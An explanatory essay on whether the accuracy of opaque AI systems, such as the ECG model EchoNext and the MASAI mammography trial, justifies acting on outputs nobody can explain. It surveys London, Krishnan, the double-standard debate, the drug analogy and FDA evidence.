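# Can accuracy justify acting on AI outputs that no one can explain?

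## What it means to act on an output no one can explain

Some AI systems answer medical, legal or financial questions correctly more often than trained professionals do, but no one can explain their individual answers, even with full access to their code and data. Engineers and philosophers call such systems opaque, or black boxes. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether people may act on their outputs. Some hold that good evidence of accuracy is enough, as it is for drugs whose mechanism is unknown. Others hold that anyone who makes decisions about other people needs reasons that they can state, check and be held to. Most of the debate concerns medicine, but courts, lenders and employers face similar questions.

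An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is cheap and common, but doctors cannot use it to diagnose structural disease, such as a failing valve or a weakened muscle. For that they order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. EchoNext, a neural network that Poterucha and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, takes an ordinary ECG and returns a risk score for structural disease. Its developers trained it on more than 700,000 ECGs, each paired with an echocardiogram. TechTarget reports that it scored 77% on a test where cardiologists reading the same ECGs scored 64%. When the doctors also saw the risk score, they reached 69%, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*. The score helped them, but they would have done better by simply adopting it. AJMC (2025)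 quotes the researchers, who thought this result worth "further exploration". The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cardiologists because, as ICNS points out, they had no medical history or physical examination to go on.

Suppose a clinician looks at a patient's ECG, sees nothing wrong, and receives a high score from EchoNext. If a senior colleague had disagreed with her, she could have asked which part of the trace looked suspicious, but with EchoNext she has only the score and the model's track record.

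### Why full access does not help

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe a neural network as a mathematical function that chains together many small functions, the neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple threshold-like function σ:

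output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A neural network that reads ECGs converts voltages into a risk score, and every step is simple arithmetic. One step might multiply inputs of 0.2 and 0.7 by weights of 1.5 and −0.4, then add the products and a constant. If the constant is zero, the sum is 0.30 − 0.28 = 0.02.

A learning algorithm sets the network's weights. Engineers start from initial values, run labelled examples through the network and measure its error with a loss function. The algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats many times. Afterwards, the engineers test the network on examples they kept out of training. If it does badly, they change the settings and train again. This procedure selects weights only for low error, so no single weight has to represent anything a cardiologist would recognise.

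That is why the clinician would gain nothing from a printout of the network's millions of numbers. Given enough lifetimes, she could redo the calculation by hand and get the same score, but she still could not say what about this heart had produced it. The full calculation would be correct but far too long to hold in mind, and it would consist of weights and sums, while she needs wave shapes and intervals. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) describes the difficulty by imagining an algorithm stopped halfway through a run, when a person could not explain its current state, reconstruct the earlier ones or predict the later ones.

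By contrast, a person can follow a small decision tree from input to output, such as the rule "refer the patient if she is over 60 and has a murmur." Size matters here as much as the type of model, since no one could follow a tree with a million branches.

### What kind of ignorance this is

The standard definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, and predates current AI systems. Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

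The weaker condition is common in medicine. A doctor who never learned how an ultrasound machine builds its picture is using an epistemically opaque process. She could learn this in a physics course, but no course would enable her to survey a large neural network. Humphreys also notes that philosophers of science had long disagreed about whether people need to know what happens inside an instrument to trust its readings, so we can't tell from the definition alone whether opacity is a problem.

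Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps, too fast, for anyone to check. A very large payroll run would also meet that description, though people understand it because they wrote its rules. Neural networks pose a further problem. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, draw on the philosopher Eric Winsberg's broader description of climate models, whose builders and users do not always fully understand which features account for the models' successes and failures. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Humphreys himself later wrote of the "representational opacity" of deep networks, meaning that nobody can tell how the model represents its subject. This is closer to the clinician's problem, since she is troubled by not knowing what the calculations are sensitive to,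 rather than by their length.

Anders Søgaard, quoted in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring 2026), defines training opacity as experts' inability to say how the training data led to the network's parameters, and inference opacity as their inability to say why an input leads to an output. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) stresses that the training procedure is entirely open, and that students in a first course often program it themselves. But someone who knows the procedure may still be unable to follow how it turned particular data into particular weights. Small changes in the starting values or the training data can lead to a different network, and Stein and Raidl argue that some of this sensitivity is inseparable from how such networks learn. Training opacity is a problem for a developer tracing the source of a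 fault, but most of the ethical argument is about inference opacity, which affects the clinician and her patient.

A system can be opaque to its users even when someone else could explain it. A company may keep the system's workings secret, or a user may lack the training to read public code. The sociologist Jenna Burrell counts both as forms of opacity, alongside the kind that comes from the scale and complexity of machine learning. The best-known secret system is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, class it as a black box because it is proprietary, but note that its documentation suggests the model is not too complex to understand. If a judge ordered the owner of COMPAS to disclose the formula, a defence lawyer could read it. The same order against the maker of a deep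 neural network would produce a printout of weights that would not explain the network's output.

### What "accurate" means

If nobody can inspect the reasoning, the case for relying on a system has to rest largely on how often it is right, and there are several ways of counting that. TechTarget runs two of them together in one sentence, giving EchoNext's 77% as the share of heart problems that it found and the cardiologists' 64% as their "accuracy". Those are different quantities. (The comparison was of accuracy.)

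Suppose a system examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Its *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, is 95%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all outputs that are right, here (90 + 855)/1,000, or 94.5%. Yet 45 of the 135 flags are wrong, so the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 90/135, or about 67%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, is 855/865, or about 99%. A doctor with a flagged patient needs the 67%, because the 94.5% describes the whole group, most of whom were healthy and easy to clear.

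Predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If *p* is the proportion of patients who are ill, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the system finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 50 healthy people. Only roughly 15% of its flags are then correct, although its accuracy rises slightly, to 95%. A system that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate in this group but would miss all 10 ill patients.

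Real tools show the same gap. *rECHOmmend*, another network that predicts structural heart disease from ECGs, has an AUROC of 0.91, which means that it scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it 91% of the time. But *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart Disease* reports a positive predictive value of 42% at the setting where the network catches 90% of cases, so more than half the people it flags do not have the disease.

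All these figures also depend on a standard for what counts as right. For EchoNext, that standard came from clinicians' interpretations of test results, which AJMC mentions as a possible source of unknown bias. The figures all describe how a system performed in a past test. *Reliability*, as distinct from accuracy, is the tendency to be right across the cases and conditions in which people will use the system. Developers and hospitals gather evidence of reliability through *validation*, which means testing the system against known outcomes or in trials.

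### Explanations and justifying reasons

People who say that a clinician needs "reasons" for following EchoNext may want either an explanation or a justifying reason. An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced this output rather than another. A *justifying reason* counts in favour of a belief or decision, whether or not it was the cause.

Explaining an output is different from having a reason to believe it, and either is possible without the other. If engineers traced a high score to a quirk of the recording machine in one clinic, where most patients happened to be very ill, they would have an excellent explanation of the score, and the clinician would have a reason to ignore it. Conversely, an echocardiogram that shows a leaking valve is a strong reason to believe that the patient is ill, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at its number. Hatherley and colleagues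 report a similar point from critics of post hoc explanations, which a second program produces after the fact. These critics argue that showing how a model reached an output does not show that anyone should accept it.

Human experts are sometimes in a similar position. The reasons a cardiologist gives for a diagnosis may not describe how she reached it, which could have been through a quick impression shaped by the thousands of ECGs she had read before. Her colleagues can still check whether her reasons are true and whether they support the diagnosis.

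A system's opacity does not by itself show that nobody has good reason to believe its outputs. Some writers nevertheless think that clinicians are not justified in accepting a recommendation if they cannot understand the reasoning behind it, which the philosopher Maya Krishnan calls the "justification problem." That claim needs an argument, because a good record on similar patients also seems to justify accepting a recommendation. But such a record supports every flag the system raises equally, whether the flag is right or wrong, and gives clinicians no information about the particular patient beyond the score.

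### Believing, acting and answering for it

Durán and Jongsma open their paper by asking whether there is sufficient reason to trust an opaque diagnosis, how physicians should act on it, and whether physicians can be responsible for it. These questions are separate, and much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to all.

The first question is whether the clinician may believe the output. What she should believe depends on the tool's predictive value. If the tool is like *rECHOmmend*, she may be justified in believing that a flagged patient has about a 42% chance of structural heart disease, provided that her patients resemble those in the test. Since the odds are slightly against the patient having the disease, she is not justified in believing that he or she has it.

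Whether she may act also depends on how much harm the action would do if the output is wrong. A 42% chance of serious disease is ample reason to order an ultrasound scan, which is harmless and will show whether the patient has the disease, but it is no reason to open the patient's chest. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a physician must be justified in believing a result to be justified in acting on it, but that this is not enough. In the ultrasound case, that belief can only be about the risk.

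The decision is harder when no one can quickly check the output. REDMOD, a model from the Mayo Clinic, looks for early pancreatic cancer on CT scans. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*, it was tested on nearly 2,000 scans that radiologists had originally read as normal, and it detected 73% of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Its specificity was between 81% and 88%, so it would also flag between 12 and 19 of every 100 healthy people. Its developers describe it as "mechanistically grounded", so it may be less opaque than EchoNext, but a doctor who goes back to a flagged scan may still see no tumour. She then has to choose between repeated scans, more invasive tests and waiting, and it may be a year or more before anyone knows whether the model was right.

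Finally, *accountability* means being required to answer for a decision to the people it affects, and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. Suppose EchoNext gives a low score, the clinician decides against a scan she had been considering, and the patient dies of valve disease. The family asks why she didn't order the scan. She can reply that the system is right more often than she is. That may be true, and it may even have made skipping the scan her best decision, but she cannot tell them what about this patient made the scan seem unnecessary. A judge who relied on a risk score from an opaque system is in the same position when a defendant asks why he is in prison and another man with a similar record is not.

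## The case that accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors may rely on a system whose outputs they cannot explain, as long as tests have shown it to be better than the alternatives. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found that London had become the figurehead of one camp and Luciano Floridi the figurehead of the other. Floridi wants to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics. The publications did not reach a consensus, and opinion did not shift towards either side over time.

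### London's argument

London begins by conceding that in some fields the ability to explain is a mark of expertise. A structural engineer knows how the site, the materials and the loads affect a bridge, and she can simulate a design before anyone builds it. She can also tell a town council why the bridge needs a pier in the river and why the colour of the railings is up to them. The council can then judge her decisions, hold her to account for avoidable mistakes and see that she isn't imposing her own preferences. If medicine worked like this, a system that returned only a score would be a poor substitute for an expert.

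Doctors know far less about the body than engineers know about bridges. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Aristotle used the word "empirics" for people who knew from experience what worked but had no theory of why. In London's retelling, the empiric knows that chicken is good for patients, while the pure theorist knows only that lean meat is healthy. Aristotle thought it best to know both, but that someone who could know only one should prefer the empiric's knowledge, because it matters more for acting successfully.

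Medical theories have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. London adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, although each had a plausible theory behind it.

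He concludes that tested results in medicine are often better supported than the theories meant to explain them. A good trial can show that a drug saves lives even if everyone is mistaken about how. He also argues that doctors' intuition is opaque. They adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that no trial has covered, and it may be unclear what they are drawing on or whether an equally qualified colleague would do the same. Their intuition is also harder to test than a computer program, which a developer can run on thousands of past cases to count its errors.

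If all this is right, a preference for explainable systems can lead to deaths. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme are ill, and an opaque system would find 90% of them while a simpler model would find 85%. Choosing the simpler model means missing 50 more ill people. London argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that patients gain enough in return.

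London also doubts that patients would gain much from models that people can read. One model for predicting which patients would return to hospital treated a negative cocaine test as a sign of higher risk. Reading the model would reveal this association, but not its cause or what the hospital should do about it. Nobody would give patients cocaine as a result, but people might mistake a more plausible association for a cause and act on it. London argues that people should therefore use a predictive model only for the task on which it has been tested, and he draws the same lesson from a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

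### The conditions London attaches

London opposes a general rule that explainability comes first. The claim covers fields in which people poorly understand the causes, and it depends on several safeguards. It is therefore narrower than the view Buijsman (2026) attributes to London in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, that accuracy is the only relevant consideration.

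Regulators would specify the tasks a system may be used for, just as they approve drugs for particular conditions, and discourage likely but untested uses. Developers would test the system on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings and look for conditions in which it fails. Before clinics adopted it, researchers would compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time, and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals would then keep auditing it as their patients and practices changed.

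EchoNext's 77% against the cardiologists' 64% would not meet the condition about trials, because those figures measure whether ECG readings were right, not whether patients did better. The same condition answers part of Buijsman's main objection, that a more accurate system need not lead to more accurate decisions, since people may ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. If doctors ignored EchoNext's correct warnings, a trial of patient outcomes would show little benefit, and by London's standard the hospital would have no case for adopting it. London therefore requires evidence that using the system helps patients, as well as evidence that it is accurate.

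London also expects the safeguards to serve some of the purposes that explanations serve in engineering. If a hospital used a system for an unapproved task, anyone could identify the mistake and hold the hospital responsible. Blackman and Veerapen add that a clinician can check whether people like her patient were well represented in the training data, much as she would with a drug trial. But both checks concern the decision to use the system, and neither would explain to a family why the clinician ordered no scan.

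### What the medical history supports

London's historical examples are evidence for testing, and it is less clear that they are evidence for opaque systems. The surgeons who performed radical mastectomies had a theory and no trials to back it up. What went wrong was that they trusted an explanation *instead of* a test. Someone who wants a model to be both explainable and well tested can accept every one of these examples, because researchers can put a simple model through the same trials as a complicated one. (Critics also object that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows why she chose it for this patient.)

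We have to choose between accuracy and explainability only if the opaque system performs better. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from task to task. Buijsman cites several studies that looked for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability and found no clear one. In the screening example, the simpler model was dangerous because of the five-point gap. If the two models had performed equally well, London's argument would not have been a reason to prefer the opaque one.

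The argument also depends on the assumption that whatever patients lose along with the explanation matters less than the extra accuracy. This is plausible for a screening test, but less so when doctors decide to stop treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) reports that families often dispute such decisions because nobody has made clear whether the treatment cannot work or the hospital is rationing it. The paper considers the reply that a more accurate prognosis might make up for an unexplained one. It might for a family that doubts the prognosis, but a family that suspects rationing wants to know the hospital's reason, which a better estimate of survival does not provide. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) accepts London's description of medical knowledge but argues that fairness requires explanations when hospitals allocate scarce resources, because one patient's gain is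 then another's loss.

### Krishnan on what interpretability is for

London weighs accuracy against interpretability, while Maya Krishnan asks why people want interpretability at all. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that interpretability is usually a means to some other end. If people can reach that end another way, they don't need to interpret the algorithm.

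On the "justification problem", Krishnan argues that knowing what caused a score would not justify a clinician in trusting it. Pedeferri (2021), summarising Krishnan's paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes its comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons were firing. According to Buijsman, Krishnan instead favours reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it. On this view, the system's track record can justify the clinician's trust.

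Another goal is detecting discrimination. According to Buijsman, Krishnan argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that engineers can correct bias without understanding the model. If a hospital finds that its system misses 8 of every 100 men with heart disease but 20 of every 100 women with it, the hospital has found a serious problem without looking inside the network. A similar test can sometimes help an individual who suspects discrimination. A lender could rerun her rejected application with only her sex changed and see whether the decision changed, although other details, such as her occupation, might still partly reveal her sex.

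Comparing outcomes requires someone to decide what counts as fair treatment. Researchers have proved that several common definitions of fairness conflict, so a system can meet one and fail another. An explanation of the network would not make it easier to choose among them.

The third end is reconciling disagreement. If a cardiologist thinks an ECG is normal and EchoNext gives a high score, she may feel that she needs its reasoning to decide which of them is right. Krishnan's general strategy suggests looking for another way to decide, and the obvious one is to compare track records. Treat the question as a simple yes or no, take the system to be right 77% of the time and the cardiologist 64%, and assume that their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

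system right, cardiologist wrong: 0.77 × 0.36 ≈ 0.277

cardiologist right, system wrong: 0.23 × 0.64 ≈ 0.147

The system is therefore right in 0.277/(0.277 + 0.147), or about 65%, of their disagreements. If she knows nothing else, she should side with it. But it will be wrong in about a third of these disagreements, and she can't identify those cases from the track records. A good explanation might help her identify them, for instance by revealing that the network had reacted to a loose electrode. An echocardiogram might too, and would be more reliable than any explanation. Krishnan's strategy therefore works well when a further test is available, but less well for REDMOD's warnings of pancreatic cancer, which doctors may be unable to check quickly.

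Krishnan does not recommend giving up the concept of interpretability. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan's statement that the paper makes no decisive case for doing so.

### Are human decisions any more transparent?

Philosophers of law and technology have done the most to develop London's remark that clinical judgement is also opaque. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to a standard that people could not meet. One of their targets is a 2018 report in which a British House of Lords committee considered it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks.

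People often misunderstand their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. A loan officer may decide largely on how much he likes an applicant in the first few seconds. One review of research found that prejudicial publicity affected judges and jurors in similar ways, despite the judges' training. A sentencing judge may say how much weight each factor received, but the mental process that set those weights remains hidden. People also tend to accept weak explanations. In a 1978 experiment, they were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if the person added "because I have to make copies", which didn't explain why that person should go first.

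Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations of algorithms, but disagree with their opponents about what those explanations should contain. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, a friend can explain that she believes she has overspent and wants to save for a house. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. A scientist could instead describe how the parts of her brain work together (the *design stance*) or the physical processes in it (the *physical stance*), but neither would help anyone judge whether staying home was sensible. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithms to resemble the friend's. For example, a car insurer might tell a customer that she would have qualified for its cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

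They would set the standard of transparency by the stakes of the decision, whether a person or an AI makes it. They accept that regulators could hold AI to stricter standards than people if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory, since those gains are the reason for using it. But they do not extend this to transparency, because they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

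Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces their case to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, wanting it to be more transparent is a mistake. The evidence about loan officers and judges only partly supports the first premise. It shows that people are poor at reporting what *caused* their decisions, but they may still be able to give justifying reasons that a colleague can check, as a cardiologist can, unlike EchoNext. The second premise is also doubtful, because if people and machines are equally opaque, we might want to make both more transparent, starting with whichever is easier to change.

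Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that explaining a machine's behavior can require examining its design. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, which explains behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, one could say that the software "believed" the nose was too high. But investigators most needed to know that a single faulty sensor could bring down the plane, and someone had to examine the design to find that out.

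Engineers can examine and change an algorithm's design, but nobody can do much to change how a judge's brain is wired. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other people do, and should by default hold algorithms to a higher standard. They accept that other considerations can override this default, for example when applying it would block a powerful but opaque system that could bring a breakthrough.

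They also doubt that intentional explanations are always available. The insurer's explanation works because everyone understands what driving at night has to do with accidents. A network that recognises dogs in photographs may instead rely on some combination of pixel values, such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

which corresponds to no belief that anyone could put into words. Changing one pixel to blue might change the answer for one picture and make no difference to the next. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such systems "proper" black boxes, and hold that people must fall back on explanations of their design.

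This is a good reply to the claim that double standards are hardly ever justified, but it gives less support to someone who wants reasons for a particular output. The aircraft software was not a neural network, and engineers who examined its design could see the flaw. Examining the design of a network that reads ECGs might reveal which patients were missing from the training data, or that a loose electrode produces high scores. A regulator should know these things before approving the system, and London's safeguards already require developers to look for such weaknesses. But the clinician would still not know what in her patient's trace had raised the score.

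## Whether AI can be treated like a drug whose mechanism is unknown

London's case relies heavily on comparing AI to drugs such as lithium, but neural networks differ from drugs in ways that may matter. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) ask what kind of comparison this is and how much it can support.

### What kind of comparison it is

Ratti and Zuchowski start from the philosopher Mary Hesse's work on how scientists reason by analogy. People often use analogies to make predictions. In 1785, Thomas Reid pointed out several features that Mars shares with Earth and thought it reasonable to suppose that Mars might have life too. If those features make life flourish on Earth, and Mars also has them, we can expect life there.

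Like machine learning, what doctors know about many drugs consists of associations, does not depend on a theory and leaves the mechanism opaque. Randomised trials let doctors manage the resulting risks, so one might predict that trials will do the same for AI.

Ratti and Zuchowski reject this prediction. It compares two complicated processes, developing a drug and building an AI system, and what it predicts is a method of testing rather than a property of either. A more serious problem is that the three shared features do not imply that trials will work, even for drugs. Doctors learned that from experience. (Historians' knowledge of what causes revolutions may be just as patchy, but nobody can run a randomised trial of revolutions.)

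They keep the comparison as what they call a *generative* analogy, which supplies a research strategy instead of a prediction. Their model is the physicist George Gamow, who in the 1950s treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code to be broken, one that translates four letters, the DNA bases, into twenty, the amino acids. The analogy gave researchers coding schemes to test. Such strategies can also fail, as when Lord Kelvin treated atoms as vortices in the 1860s and physicists largely abandoned the idea because it was unproductive.

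The history of medicine is weaker support for acting on unexplained AI outputs than it first appears. It gives researchers a good reason to try the methods that worked for drugs, but they still have to show that those methods work for AI.

### What carries over from drug testing

The strategy comes from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who argued that drug development produces information as well as molecules. A pill is useful only at certain doses, for certain patients and for certain purposes. They call the drug together with these conditions an "intervention ensemble" and divide it into the treatment (such as dose and timing), the population (such as age and diagnosis) and the outcome (what to measure and for how long).

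Ratti and Zuchowski propose a "learning ensemble" for AI that also has three dimensions. The first, the "boundaries of reliability", covers the circumstances in which developers built the system, including its data, hardware and intended users. The performance dimension covers how well the system performs, for which groups of patients, and why the developers chose those measures of performance. The functional dimension covers what the system's outputs are for.

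Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish what a tool does, such as turning a screw, from what people use it to achieve, such as hanging a painting. The pneumonia model mentioned earlier correctly predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Their risk was lower because hospitals treated them aggressively. But someone deciding who most needs a bed has to know how likely patients are to die without that treatment, which the model did not predict. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that the developers should have documented this mismatch, and they see no need for a simpler model.

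A good ensemble of evidence gives people reason to believe that a system works in its original setting and lets them judge whether it will work in a new one. Ratti and Zuchowski think this evidence makes transparency redundant, because people can use it to manage the risks of opacity without removing the opacity itself.

One of Ratti and Zuchowski's own examples casts doubt on their claim that transparency is redundant. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported that machine learning could detect cancer from traces of microbial DNA in tissue samples, with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. Gihawi and colleagues later showed that errors in the data invalidated the result. Databases of microbes contain many mislabelled human sequences, so the original researchers had mistaken human DNA for microbial DNA. Proper documentation of the data might have raised suspicion, but the models had also picked out microbes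 that nobody had ever reported in humans, including some from extreme environments. Critics could notice this only because they could see which microbes the models had picked out, and a network that reads ECGs does not provide such a list. Ratti and Zuchowski do include post hoc explanation tools in their framework, to catch networks that rely on irrelevant features, but this is hard to reconcile with their claim about transparency.

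### Molecules stay the same

A lithium tablet contains the same active substance in every hospital, whereas an AI system may be used with different scanners, patients and record-keeping habits, and its developers may retrain it. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen argues that drug trial results often transfer to ordinary practice, while a model may perform much worse at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the algorithm and its training data, and that people can detect it if the development process is open. They add that an explainable model can also fail in a new setting.

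The effectiveness of drugs is also less stable than the objection assumes. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic even though its molecule stays the same. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a similar case in which a model learns to recognise COVID-19 from its symptoms, then does worse as the virus mutates and the symptoms change.

People can tell more easily which changes matter for an antibiotic than for an unexplained AI system. Doctors know that antibiotics act on bacteria, so laboratories know to test for resistance. A developer who doesn't know what a network is sensitive to can't tell whether a new scanner will affect its results. Ratti and Zuchowski concede that people could foresee the COVID-19 problem only if they knew that the model relied on those symptoms, or could connect its workings to what they knew about the disease. Without that knowledge, the hospital has to keep measuring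 the system's results. The comparison with drugs still holds, but AI needs more checking after approval than a drug with a known target.

Changes to the software itself pose a separate problem, because developers expect to release new versions, whereas a chemist who alters a molecule has made a new drug. IntuitionLabs, a company that has analysed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI devices, considers "predetermined change control plans" the most significant recent tool for regulating devices over their lifetime. In these plans, the developer states in advance which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA then authorises the device together with a procedure for changing it, an arrangement with no close equivalent for a pill.

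### Drugs act on bodies, outputs act on judgements

A drug has most of its effect whether or not the doctor believes in it, but a risk score affects a patient only if somebody acts on it. Two doctors may act differently on the same score, so an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions, as Buijsman pointed out.

Researchers can deal with this by testing the software and its users together, but the result then applies to that combination. Good results from specialists with plenty of time are weak evidence about what hurried general practitioners would do with the same system. This is why Ratti and Zuchowski list the intended users among the boundaries of reliability.

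Drugs and opaque AI also differ in which step is unexplained, and a trial can't remove that difference. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, and only what happens after he swallows the tablet is unexplained. If an opaque network had made the diagnosis, the reasons for the diagnosis would be unexplained before any drug was chosen.

Laboratory tests are a closer comparison than drugs. A doctor may not understand the chemistry behind a potassium reading, but she knows that it measures potassium and knows what too much potassium does to the heart. An AI score for structural heart disease does not correspond to any one substance or measurement. It is more like a colleague's overall opinion, except that the doctor can't ask how it was reached.

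### MASAI, the closest parallel to a drug trial

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers tested AI much as they would test a drug. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) describes it as the first randomised controlled trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

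ICT&health reports that, in the trial's interim results, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers. But finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have harmed them. The trial's main outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, was therefore more informative. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

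Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, published the final results:

| | With AI | Standard screening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers against 93. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, and decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening met the criterion because the upper end of that interval was below 1.20.

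The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The AI group had fewer aggressive cancers, for example 38 larger or more advanced tumours against 48. ICT&health credits the software with this difference in its headline, but Gommers and colleagues present the counts only as a description. The evidence on sensitivity is firmer, because screening with AI caught a statistically significantly larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms.

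This is good evidence for London's side. The researchers learned that the new form of screening was safe enough by the standard they had set, without having to explain any risk score. In an earlier draft of their paper, *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski cite MASAI as a study modelled closely on drug trials, though they warn that developers can't apply the whole process used for drugs to AI unchanged.

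The trial has limits that a drug trial would lack or have to a lesser degree. Radiologists still read every mammogram in the screening programme it tested, so we can learn little from it about software working alone. It also took almost five years from the first enrolment to the final publication. A software company could replace its product several times in that period, and someone would then have to decide whether the results still applied. Finally, interval cancers are an important outcome, but researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to learn whether more of them survived.

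### What evidence most devices have

Few AI devices have been tested in a trial like MASAI. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,614 on the FDA's list as of September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. According to IntuitionLabs, 96.2% of them reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA may ask for some testing, but the manufacturer doesn't have to show that patients do better with its product. The maker of a new drug normally has to provide results from large randomised trials.

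Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and four of those trials were retrospective. Among the 1,059 radiology devices, they could link only three. Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Only three had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

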